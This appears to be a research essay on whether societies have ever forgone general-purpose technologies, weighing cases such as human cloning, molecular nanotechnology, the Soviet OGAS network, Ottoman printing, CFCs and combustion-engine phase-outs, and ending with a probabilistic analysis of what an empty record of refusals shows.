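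In June 2026 the EU adopted new rules for plants whose DNA breeders have altered at chosen points, or to which they have added genes from plants that could breed with them. The European Commission says the rules will apply from 17 July 2028. Plants with only a few changes, of a kind that ordinary breeding could produce, will count as conventional. More heavily modified plants will stay under the existing rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or kill insects cannot count as conventional, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. If farmers take up the lightly edited plants after 2028, the code for those plants will change from "restricted" to "delayed", while a crop like MON810 will remain "restricted".

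Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In the United States, a clause that Congress has renewed in spending laws since 2015 stops the drug regulator from considering applications to try it. Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent such births (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). Two months later, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. One motive for changing the law is that patients treated by editing their own cells can still pass the disease on (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer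 to becoming a reality*). This branch is "forgone" so far, but with low confidence, because one scientist has already broken the restraint and others want to end it lawfully.

Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain banned it in 2001, and the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban on human cloning in a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it, but several states ban it. A company called Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never supplied proof.

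The legal status of human cloning is clearer than whether it would work. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone a mammal from an adult cell. Chinese researchers announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. No responsible doctor would offer a human procedure with that failure rate. But animal breeders have improved their methods with practice, which the bans prevent in humans. Informed people have had good reason to think that human cloning could be made to work, so "forgone" is the better code, with medium confidence.

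### How finely to divide a technology

The same history supports different verdicts depending on what counts as one technology.

| Unit | Place | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology as a whole | World | Adopted |
| The experiments postponed in 1974 and 1975 | World | Delayed |
| Growing genetically modified crops | World | Adopted |
| Growing genetically modified crops | European Union | Restricted |
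| Heritable genome editing | World | Forgone so far, low confidence |
| Human cloning | World | Forgone so far, medium confidence |

Someone can argue either that people never refuse technologies or that they sometimes do by choosing how broadly to define a technology. Under a broad definition, one surviving branch is enough to make the whole technology "adopted", while under a narrow enough definition, a banned use counts as a separate technology that was refused.

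Judging a technology only as a whole can make refusal look almost impossible even when it is common. Suppose a technology has ten branches and people forgo each one with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others. On average they forgo three branches, and the chance that they forgo at least one is about 97 per cent. But the chance that they forgo all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A general-purpose technology has many uses by definition, so a historian who counts it as forgone only if people have forgone every use will almost never find an example.

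In practice, the branches of a technology are not independent. A worldwide ban on recombinant DNA in 1975 would have stopped insulin made in bacteria, genetically modified maize and much else at once. The best time to forgo a whole technology is therefore before it branches, which is also when its potential for wide use is hardest to prove.

A reasonable rule is to count a technology as a separate candidate only if people could have made a single decision about it and it had wide potential of its own. Recombinant DNA in 1974 meets both conditions. Human cloning meets only the first, because most industries would have little use for copies of people. Under this rule, biotechnology gives one candidate, which people adopted. The branches they refused are evidence for a different claim, that a society can adopt a general-purpose technology and still reject some of its uses.

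The rule also has to apply to the successes. If cloning is a separate technology from biotechnology, then electric lighting, motors and the telegraph are separate from electricity, and each counts as another success. Splitting only the technologies that people refused would inflate the rate of refusal.

### Whether one generation is long enough

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view that people cannot control technology. But they argue that even fully developed cloning would take many decades, or centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. It has been feasible for only about one human generation. They therefore consider the fact that nobody has developed it weak evidence about whether people could resist a technology that offers large advantages immediately.

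A rough calculation suggests that human cloning would have raised a country's output only slowly. Suppose a country had started cloning its most productive people in 2000, clones made up 1 per cent of births, and every clone grew up to be twice as productive as the average worker. If people work from 20 to 64, only six of the 45 age groups in the 2025 workforce would include clones. Clones would make up about 0.13 per cent of workers and raise output by about the same percentage. By 2045 the gain would still be only about 0.6 per cent. Rival governments had little reason to hurry, so their restraint is weak evidence about what they would do under pressure.

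The defence also relies on the fact that children take a long time to grow up, which anyone could have known in 1997, when scientists announced Dolly's birth. People could therefore have used the defence to predict which technologies would be easy to forgo, which they couldn't have done with an explanation invented afterwards.

The defence is less convincing about individuals. A fertility clinic could have charged for cloning long before any clone reached working age, and some infertile or bereaved people would have paid. The bans have held despite that incentive, though it was probably small. Heritable editing is a harder test of restraint because the benefit to a family comes at birth. A couple who carry a serious genetic disease might have a healthy child within a year. Restraint has been weaker in this case, with one known breach and a company asking to proceed, which is consistent with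 the defence. But most such couples can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so editing offers a unique benefit to relatively few people.

Crops are a still better test, because farmers can profit from a new seed in one season. In the countries that grow the main genetically modified crops, modified varieties generally cover over 90 per cent of the area planted with those crops, according to MAFF. Much of Europe has refused to grow them for over 25 years. Cloning takes longer to pay off, but modified crops do not have that delay, so it cannot explain the refusal. A defender could say that modified crops give a quick but modest advantage, and that Europe gets some of the benefit through imports. That is plausible, but it explains the refusal by the size of the advantage, not its timing.

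Like the substitutes defence, this one must also apply to technologies that succeeded. Early electricity did not test human restraint if only quick national advantages count, because it took decades to raise productivity across the economy. If quick private profits are enough, Europe's refusal to grow genetically modified crops counts as a case of restraint.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Bekar and colleagues cite a 1996 book, subtitled *Molecular Speculations on Global Abundance*, for nanotechnology's early promise. The book is mainly about molecular machines that would build things, a much more ambitious idea than most of what laboratories now call nanotechnology.

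The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Most chemists mix molecules and let random collisions bring them together. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them against a growing structure where each reaction was meant to happen. Factories full of such machines could make strong materials, computers, medical devices and more machines, with almost every atom where the designer wanted it. If this method worked, it could change most of manufacturing.

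Speed is the obvious problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one tool placing an atom every second would need about 1.6 million billion years to build a gram of diamond. Drexler proposed using enormous numbers of fast machines in parallel. A million billion arms, each placing a million atoms a second, would finish in under a minute. But somebody would have to build the arms first, and each would have to make very few mistakes.

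Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines impossible. He gave two reasons in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there would not be room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

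Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. A tool would bring one reactive group to the right position, and ordinary chemistry would complete the reaction, much as enzymes and the cell's protein-making machinery position molecules. In their 2003 letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would not depend on water or living cells.

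Drexler was more convincing in the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's broader doubt is harder to dismiss. Cells show that molecular machines can build some things, but not that machines can build diamond in a vacuum at high speed. Researchers have used the tips of scanning microscopes to move single atoms and make individual chemical bonds. These experiments show that position can control a reaction, but they are far from demonstrating a working factory.

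The American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and was spending over a billion dollars a year on it by 2005. The initiative defined the field by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, so most of the money went to materials, electronics, chemistry and medicine rather than molecular manufacturing. An early version of the 2003 law on nanotechnology called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the government, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rate of the systems Drexler had in mind. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

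Three explanations are possible, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone | Minutes or letters in which funders expected it to work and refused because of the danger | Public alarm about runaway self-copying machines, but no general ban or known decision of this kind |
| Starved of funds | Proposals that passed technical review but lost their funding for other reasons | Large nanotechnology budgets with little for molecular manufacturing |
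| Unworkable | A well-funded programme that kept missing its early targets | Serious objections from chemists, but no large programme to test them |

The public alarm may have mattered indirectly. Scientists seeking money for new materials had a reason to distance themselves from stories about machines that consume the world, and Drexler believed this was partly why they rejected his programme. But they also had technical doubts, and a funder can sincerely have both concerns.

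The absence of a working machine is only weak evidence of impossibility if no large programme has tried to build one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in 2000 an observer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the machines could work. If they could, a large programme might have had an 80 per cent chance of producing a convincing demonstration by now, and scattered small projects only 10 per cent. The observer should lower the estimate to about 17 per cent after a large programme failed, but only to about 47 per cent after years of small projects without success.

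Other governments also had the chance to fund the idea. If they had judged it independently and all declined, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But many set up nanotechnology programmes soon after the American one, and some may have copied its priorities along with its name.

None of the five codes fits this case. "Forgone" is wrong because nobody seems to have decided against the technology, and "technically failed" is wrong because nobody has tested it. The accurate entry is "untested", with neglect as the main known cause. A historian who left such cases out would lose the ones where a lack of support can be mistaken for a lack of potential. Patents for coatings and particles cannot settle the matter, because they are evidence about a different technology with the same name.

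### OGAS

OGAS, the Russian abbreviation for "all-state automated system", was meant to collect and process information for running the Soviet economy. Its main designer was Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. From 1962 he planned a network with a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and as many as 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. Officials would have used it to track supplies, production and labour. Authorised users would have been able to reach the system from anywhere, and an early version would have replaced much paper money with electronic payments.

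In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that a full Soviet commitment to computer control could give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage in production by 1970. The Soviet project does fairly well against a strict standard for listing candidates, because it was planned for use throughout the economy and because smaller computer networks, including military ones, already worked.

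In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, suggested that civilian planners share the computers of a military network, and the army dismissed him. Glushkov's later project got much further, but it threatened officials who controlled economic information. The statistical office, the planning agency and the finance ministry all had reasons to worry about who would run the network. Factory managers had reason to oppose any network, because they often misreported their output and supplies.

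The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were away. Glushkov said that the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, praised a computer that controlled lights and music for hens on a poultry farm near Minsk, and suggested starting with simple uses like that. The Politburo supported more computer centres but refused to fund the national network. Ministries then built hundreds of separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

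There were financial and technical reasons to refuse the network. Glushkov had estimated its cost at about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. Soviet telephone lines were poor, computers were scarce, and a faster network would have carried the managers' false figures more quickly. Nobody seems to have refused it because it was too dangerous for the world. Much of the story of the 1970 meeting comes from recollections that Glushkov dictated shortly before his death in 1982, and he had good reason to blame his opponents rather than his design. If "OGAS" means Glushkov's national planning network, the right code is "forgone", with medium confidence, and the recorded reasons should be cost and rivalry between ministries.

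The code again depends on how finely one divides the technology. If the unit is computer networking, the Soviet Union's code changes to "delayed", because Soviet institutions connected to international networks around 1990, and the code for the world is "adopted".

People now call OGAS a "Soviet internet", and Maas includes it among his examples of restraint, mainly because they know that an American network, the ARPANET, led to the internet. The American Defense Department connected the ARPANET's first computers in 1969 so that research centres could share expensive machines. Its users soon wanted it for messages too, and its successor, the internet, spread to shopping, broadcasting, banking and many other uses. Without that example, histories of Soviet planning would probably describe OGAS as an overambitious accounting system. If the Defense Department had also refused to pay, the ARPANET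 might be remembered only as a minor project for sharing computers, and nobody could identify either project as a lost general-purpose technology.

The American success can also lead readers to overestimate what OGAS would have become. The internet showed that computer networks had enormous potential, but it became general partly because people could connect their own machines and invent uses without asking a central planner. OGAS was designed with a hierarchy of official centres and a list of authorised users. If the Politburo had funded it, engineers might have opened it to new uses over time, or it might have remained a better way to track industrial output.

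### Where the codings remain uncertain

| Candidate | Main code | What remains uncertain | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Adopted | Whether the bans on cloning and heritable editing will last | Changes in national law, and breaches of it |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Untested | Whether the machines can work at a useful speed and cost | A funded programme with targets set in advance |
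| OGAS | Forgone by the Soviet Union | Whether it would have worked, and whether it would have become general | Technical reviews and minutes from before the refusal |

Biotechnology, nanotechnology and computer networks are all in use, so a list of technologies under those names would show three successes and no refusals. People refused or neglected something narrower in each field: a use of biotechnology, a programme within nanotechnology, and one country's design for a network. A historian has to look within each field to find the missing part, and then has to show that it had wide potential of its own.

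None of these cases clearly refutes the strong wording, that nobody can forgo a candidate. Human cloning is the clearest worldwide refusal but had a narrow range of uses. Molecular nanotechnology promised the widest uses, but nobody knows whether it works. OGAS comes closest to refuting it, because a government considered a plan for its whole economy and turned it down. But only one government made that decision, and another country had connected its first computers the year before.

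## Check cases where giving up the technology would be visible

When people stop a technology early, nobody can be sure how widely they would have used it, which is why OGAS and molecular nanotechnology are hard to judge. Two kinds of case avoid this problem. In a local refusal, one society goes without a technology that spreads elsewhere, so we can judge how general it is from its use in other societies. In a late renunciation, a society gives up something it already uses across most of its economy, so we can judge from that society's own past. No definition can exclude these cases, because the technology has already become general-purpose somewhere. They are also unlikely to go unrecorded, since there are usually plenty of documents about a technology with millions of users.

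### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Bekar and colleagues count the printing press as a general-purpose technology on their broader definition. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450. The Ottoman Empire ruled much of south-eastern Europe and the Middle East, but it had no press for Ottoman Turkish, its language of government, until the 1720s. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) describes how İbrahim Müteferrika and Mehmed Said Efendi obtained the sultan's permission in 1727 and published their first book in 1729.

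Few others followed. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Istanbul produced 24 such titles between 1727 and 1800, or about one every three years, totaling roughly 13,000 copies. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles in 15 to 20 million copies by 1500.

The Ottomans knew about printing long before they adopted it for their own language. Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, followed by Armenians in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. The authorities sometimes intervened because they objected to what these presses printed. Soldiers destroyed the Greek press in 1628 after Jesuit missionaries persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda and left the other Armenian presses alone.

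### The evidence for a ban

Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. If they are right, this is an unusually clear case of a government refusing a general-purpose technology. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the ban is a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that nineteenth-century Ottoman writers and twentieth-century historians later repeated.

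The historian Ann Blair, who taught Schwartz, summarises Schwartz's research on the supposed Ottoman printing ban in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). The earliest source for the ban is a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Schwartz could confirm only two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected European merchants selling Arabic books, and the other gave Müteferrika permission to print. Count Marsigli, an Italian who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, wrote that people commonly believed in a ban but were wrong.

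*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports a Turkish scholar's finding that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a genuine edict from the 1480s could be missing too. But a death penalty in force for 240 years should have left some later trace, such as a trial or a request for an exemption, and nobody has produced one.

The evidence is better for a narrower restriction, on printing in Arabic type. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there were not allowed to use Arabic type. In 1634 the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman was planning a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin. He wrote that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters, because the Turks did not want anyone printing in Arabic type (Sabev).

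Coşgel and colleagues conclude that the Ottomans severely restricted printing in Arabic script whether or not the famous edict is genuine. They point out that printers in Istanbul had the necessary skills, yet before the eighteenth century every printed book in Arabic script in the empire came from abroad. They also cite the decree of 1727, in which printing was to be "unveiled like a bride", but that phrase could equally describe the end of a ban or the introduction of a novelty. The travellers' reports are more persuasive. Officials probably did stop non-Muslims from printing in Arabic script, but it is much less clear that any sultan forbade Muslims to print.

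### Demand, scribes and religion

If few people in the Ottoman Empire wanted printed books, there was little to refuse. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a printed Arabic edition of Avicenna's medical textbook in an Istanbul bookshop. The bookseller could not sell it, although it was handsome and cost much less than a manuscript copy. The Italian press that printed it in 1593 also had trouble selling it. An eighteenth-century inventory found 810 unsold copies in Florence, along with 1,967 of a work on geometry (Sabev). The empire already had many copyists, libraries and second-hand booksellers.

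Ayalon objects that Europe was also poor and mostly illiterate when printing arrived, yet printing flourished there. He thinks the hardest fact to explain is the lack of a boom after 1727, when Müteferrika had official permission, machinery and the support of leading religious scholars. This is good evidence of weak demand, but the permission excluded Islamic law, theology and commentary on the Qur'an, which might have sold best. We can't infer from the slow sales of dictionaries and histories how an unrestricted press would have done.

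Scribes had an obvious reason to object to printing. Marsigli, who denied that there was a ban, wrote that Istanbul had 80,000 copyists in the late seventeenth century and thought the Turks avoided printing to protect the copyists' livelihoods. But the scribes' guild of Paris also fought the press and delayed it by only about 20 years, so something else probably strengthened the scribes' position in Istanbul.

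Coşgel and colleagues think the Ottoman sultans restricted printing because they depended on religious scholars. In their model, a ruler's revenue is β × S, where S is the surplus society produces and β is the share the ruler can collect. Religious scholars raised β by telling people that the sultan ruled rightfully, and they had this influence because people learned from them in person. Printing would have raised S but lowered β by letting people learn from books. If it raised the surplus from 100 to 120 and lowered the sultan's share from 10 to 8 per cent, his revenue would fall from 10 to 9.6, so he would do better to forbid printing even though it made the country richer. The model also explains why the same sultans quickly adopted firearms, which raised both S and β.

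Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, doubts that religious scholars and calligraphers were enemies of the press. Scholars checked Müteferrika's books for errors, and the people who revived the press after his death were mostly senior scholars. Calligraphers later helped make printed books look attractive to people used to manuscripts. This is strong evidence about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries but less useful for the sixteenth, because people who would have opposed a new technology may still take jobs in it once the government has approved it.

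### What one empire can show about the world

The Ottoman Empire, a powerful state, went without printing in its main language for almost 280 years after Gutenberg, while its neighbours and some of its own subjects used the technology. The case should be coded "delayed" because the empire did eventually adopt printing, and the cause was probably a mixture of restriction and weak demand. The length of the delay still counts against any version of the argument in which competition soon forces every society to adopt a general-purpose technology.

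The delay may have done the empire great harm. *Imperial Rule and Long-Run Development* (Popescu and Popa, 2022) compares counties on either side of a former Ottoman border in Romania. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, literacy was several times higher on the side the Ottomans had not ruled. Popescu and Popa argue that late printing was an important reason, but their comparison measures the effect of Ottoman rule as a whole. The Romanian principalities of Wallachia and Moldavia, which paid tribute to the sultan, also had presses that printed in Greek and Cyrillic by the seventeenth century, so a restriction on Arabic type cannot directly explain why fewer people could read there.

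The case is weak evidence about whether the whole world could have gone without printing. A sultan could restrict presses in his own territory, but no European ruler could do this effectively, because a printer banned in one state could move to the next. Coşgel and colleagues give this as one reason why printing spread so fast in Europe. A worldwide refusal would have required dozens of rival governments to hold back together, and nobody attempted that. The empire could also import books and adopt the mature technology when it wanted to. Historians mention military defeats, closer contact with France and the sultans' declining dependence on religious scholars as reasons the empire's refusal ended.

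The Amish of North America are a much clearer case of deliberate refusal. Around 1920, many of their churches decided that members should not connect their homes to the electricity grid, and most still follow that rule. About 400,000 people now belong to Amish communities. Many use batteries, diesel engines or compressed air, and they sell goods to neighbours who have mains electricity and go to hospitals that depend on it. A community can therefore refuse much of a general-purpose technology for a century, but the Amish have done so inside a country that uses it everywhere.

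### Chlorofluorocarbons and asbestos

The best-known cases of giving up a technology after it was widely adopted involve materials. Chlorofluorocarbons are synthetic chemicals that engineers at General Motors developed around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. Asbestos is a natural mineral fibre that resists heat. Both were used in many industries before governments restricted them.

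| | Chlorofluorocarbons | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Refrigerators, air conditioning, aerosol sprays, foams, cleaning electronics | Insulation, cement sheets and pipes, brake linings, floor tiles, fireproof cloth |
| Early warning | 1974, when two chemists calculated that they could damage the ozone layer | 1898, when British factory inspectors reported harm to workers |
| Phase-out | Richer countries ended most production by 1996, and the rest of the world by 2010 | Britain banned the last type in 1999; dozens of other countries have bans, but many do not |
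| Replacements | Other refrigerants, hydrocarbons, pump sprays, water-based cleaning | Glass fibre, mineral wool, cellulose and synthetic fibres |
| What remains | Old equipment and foams, and some use in making other chemicals | Millions of older buildings, and mines that still produce over a million tonnes a year |

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons as a plausible case of restraint that it has not investigated, and the case is a strong one. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, and in 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning dramatically over Antarctica each spring. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later amendment created a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined, so the ban is worldwide. In 2018 scientists sampling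 the air found that emissions of one banned chemical had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there took action.

Substitutes made it much easier to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, but they were not all ready beforehand. Electronics firms, for example, did not yet have a satisfactory replacement for the ones they used to clean circuit boards. The original Montreal Protocol required richer countries only to halve their consumption by 1998. Governments moved to a full phase-out in the early 1990s, as alternatives improved. The restrictions themselves encouraged firms to look for alternatives, so governments are not limited to banning what industry has already replaced.

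Asbestos is a weaker example of restraint. Britain banned it completely only 101 years after the inspectors' warning. The United States did not ban the import and use of the last type used there until 2024, and it gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to change over. Asbestos is coded "restricted" for the world as a whole, though countries such as Britain have forgone new uses of it.

Neither chlorofluorocarbons nor asbestos was a general-purpose technology, even if we ignore the disputed requirement that there be no close substitutes. Both had many uses, but neither kept improving as electric motors and computers did. Chlorofluorocarbons came closer to meeting the third criterion, that a technology lead its users to further inventions, because safe refrigerants helped air conditioning spread to homes, offices and cars. But most of those inventions depended on refrigeration, which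 continued with different chemicals. Asbestos mostly made existing products cheaper or more fireproof. Suleyman and Bhaskar are therefore right that the Montreal Protocol did not stop a general-purpose technology. It is still evidence about enforcement, because nearly 200 governments ended a profitable practice together and have kept to the decision for decades.

### The internal combustion engine

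The internal combustion engine is a better test, because it appears on many lists of general-purpose technologies and several governments have passed laws to phase out one of its main uses. European Union rules, as they stood in November 2026, would require new cars to emit no carbon dioxide by 2035, which in practice rules out petrol and diesel.

The EU may soon relax its target of a 100 per cent cut in car CO2 emissions by 2035. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90 per cent cut instead. Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* reports that the three largest centrist groups in the European Parliament then agreed on 87.5 per cent. The Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure by 48 votes to 30 on 4 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The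 committee also wants to lower the 2035 target for vans from 100 to 80 per cent, and to let manufacturers offset some emissions by using low-carbon steel made in the EU. The centre-right EPP Group, which led the change, describes the vote as reversing the ban on combustion engines. The vote settled only the committee's draft position for negotiations, so the 100 per cent target remained law.

An 87.5 per cent cut in emissions from new cars in 2035, unlike a 100 per cent cut, would still allow a sizeable share of them to have combustion engines. If those cars emitted as much as the average new car of 2021, they could make up one in eight new cars. If they were all hybrids that emitted half as much, they could make up one in four.

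Other governments have moved both toward and away from phasing out petrol and diesel cars. Ethiopia banned imports of them in 2024. In 2025 the British government confirmed that it would end sales of new cars that run only on petrol or diesel in 2030, but allow sales of new hybrids until 2035. That year the US Congress cancelled the federal permission California needed for its own 2035 phase-out.

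Even the strictest of these rules would not mean giving up the engine. They apply to new cars and vans, so people could keep driving the ones they own, and they do not cover ships, tractors or emergency generators. Someone coding the case in late 2026 would have to record the engine as "adopted" worldwide, with restrictions on one important use that have mostly not taken effect.

### Replacement and forgoing

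If the phase-outs succeed and electric motors take over completely, whether humanity has forgone the combustion engine will depend on whether we count replacement as forgoing. According to Bekar and colleagues, the three-masted sailing ship has almost completely disappeared, and the classic Victorian steam engine survives only in specialised niches. Yet we wouldn't say that people gave up sea transport or mechanical power, because they found better ways to get them.

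A country that refuses nuclear power loses only the difference between nuclear power and the next best source of electricity, and the same reasoning applies to engines. Suppose an electric van costs €3,000 more over its lifetime than a diesel one. A country that requires electric vans gives up €3,000 per van but keeps road transport. A country that banned diesel vans and had no other vans would lose everything vans do for it. Only the second country would be forgoing a technology in the sense that matters for the claim.

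This way of counting is reasonable, but it brings back a little of the definitional bias. A society determined to give up a technology will look hard for a replacement, and if it finds a good one, the case no longer counts as forgoing. The Montreal Protocol's ban on chlorofluorocarbons would have looked like a much greater sacrifice if chemists had failed to find other refrigerants. It is best to keep two counts, one of technologies that governments forced people to replace and one of those that people gave up and did without. The chlorofluorocarbon ban belongs in the first, and so will the European rules on cars if they take effect.

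### Whether anyone has done without

The second count appears to be zero for general-purpose technologies. The longer lists include the wheel and writing, and both have disappeared from places that once used them. Carts became rare across much of the Middle East in late antiquity and stayed rare for more than a thousand years, but merchants had switched to pack camels because camels were cheaper. In Greece, people stopped writing after the Mycenaean palaces collapsed around 1200 BC and started again about four centuries later with a different script. They had no replacement in between, but nobody had decided to give writing up, and mainly palace clerks had used it before the collapse.

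The lack of known cases is more informative here than it is for technologies that people stopped early, which most definitions exclude from the count. If France had given up electricity in 1950, electricity would still be a general-purpose technology, and histories of France would mention it. Since such a case would be easy to see and nobody has found one, it probably hasn't happened. The weak version of the claim, that no society has given up a technology already used across most of its economy, therefore looks true, provided that replacing a technology doesn't count as giving it up.

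Hardly any society has tried to give up a general-purpose technology, so there is little evidence about whether one could. Mohandas Gandhi condemned railways and modern machinery in 1909, but independent India built more of both. The Khmer Rouge came closer after taking power in Cambodia in 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money and made most of the population farm with very little machinery. But they planned to export rice to buy industrial equipment, so they did not intend to give up machines permanently. A Vietnamese invasion removed them from power in 1979. Governments have seriously tried to phase out one major use of the combustion engine, but only once a replacement was on sale.

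There have been almost no attempts to give up a general-purpose technology after people have come to depend on it, which mainly shows that people have not wanted to. Few voters would support a politician who proposed abolishing electricity, for example. This is a good reason to expect few such renunciations in future, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if one or more governments had a strong reason to give up such a technology and tried. If twenty governments had tried and all had failed, the record would be strong evidence that it cannot be done.

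## Calculate what a record with no cases shows

If nobody has ever forgone a general-purpose technology, how much that tells us about the next one depends on how many real chances people had to refuse one and how likely we would be to know today if they had. Nobody knows either number, but trying plausible values shows how much the argument depends on them.

### Zero out of twenty-four

The twenty-four technologies that Suleyman and Bhaskar mention come from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book, and people adopted all of them. Dividing zero refusals by 24 gives an estimated refusal probability of zero, which is far too confident. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against the same mistake. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct during keyhole surgery cannot conclude that it will never happen.

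Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate. If something has happened S times in T trials, the rule puts the probability of its happening in the next trial at

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains that the rule comes from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updating on the trials, and taking the average of the updated distribution. With no refusals in 24 trials, the estimated probability of a refusal is 1/26, or about 4 per cent.

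We can also ask how high the true probability could be. If people forgo each technology with probability r, the chance that they forgo none of 24 is (1 − r)^24. This chance is 5 per cent when r is about 12 per cent and smaller when r is higher, so statisticians call 12 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. For samples of more than 30, Eypasch and colleagues approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Our sample is smaller, but the approximation still gives 12.5 per cent, close to the exact answer.

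Both figures assume that the trials are comparable and independent. Zabell (1989) describes the usual setting for Laplace's rule as an experiment that people can, at least in principle, repeat indefinitely. The list of twenty-four doesn't fit that description, since it runs from the domestication of plants, some 10,000 years ago, to nanotechnology. Mokyr complains that it mixes inputs to many products, such as engines, with things that produce one kind of output with many uses, such as ships and printing presses. He also doubts that factory production is a technique.

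The entries are also not independent. The iron steamship needed the steam engine, the car needed the internal combustion engine, and the internet needed computers. If the twenty-four entries amount to only ten independent trials, Laplace's estimate rises to 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and the upper bound rises to about 26 per cent.

### Refusals that would not show up

A more serious problem is that a list of technologies in wide use has no place for one that somebody stopped early. To correct for this, we can compare two hypotheses:

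- Hypothesis A: people cannot forgo a candidate.
- Hypothesis B: people forgo each candidate with probability r.

Let N be the number of candidates there have ever been, including those nobody remembers. Let v be the visibility, meaning the probability that a forgone candidate would appear in the record as a forgone general-purpose technology. Under hypothesis B, a candidate appears as a refusal only if people forgo it and the record shows that they did, which has a probability of r × v. The chance that none of the N candidates appears as a refusal is therefore

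(1 − rv)^N

Under hypothesis A, the record is certain to be empty, so the strength of the evidence for A over B is 1 divided by the expression above. The table shows the results for 30 candidates, with an r of 10 per cent in every column except the last.

| Visibility | Chance of an empty record under B | Strength of the evidence for A | Probability of A, starting from even odds | 95 per cent upper bound on r |
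|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24 to 1 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4.7 to 1 | 82% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.8 to 1 | 65% | 48% |
| 0 | 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | None |

If every refusal would appear in the record, finding none is strong evidence that people cannot refuse a general-purpose technology. If only one refusal in five would appear, finding none is weak evidence and is compatible with people having forgone nearly half of all candidates. If no refusal could appear, finding none is not evidence either way. This is the case for technologies stopped early whenever the definition of a general-purpose technology requires wide use.

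Defining the class by potential raises visibility above zero, but nobody has measured by how much. In the earlier example, a careful historian found three of ten stopped technologies, so visibility was 0.3. At that level, the evidence for A would be about 2.5 to 1, enough to raise someone's confidence in A from 50 to 71 per cent.

With evidence this weak, people mostly keep believing what they believed before. At a visibility of 0.2, someone who was 90 per cent sure of hypothesis A becomes 94 per cent sure, and someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance moves to 17 per cent.

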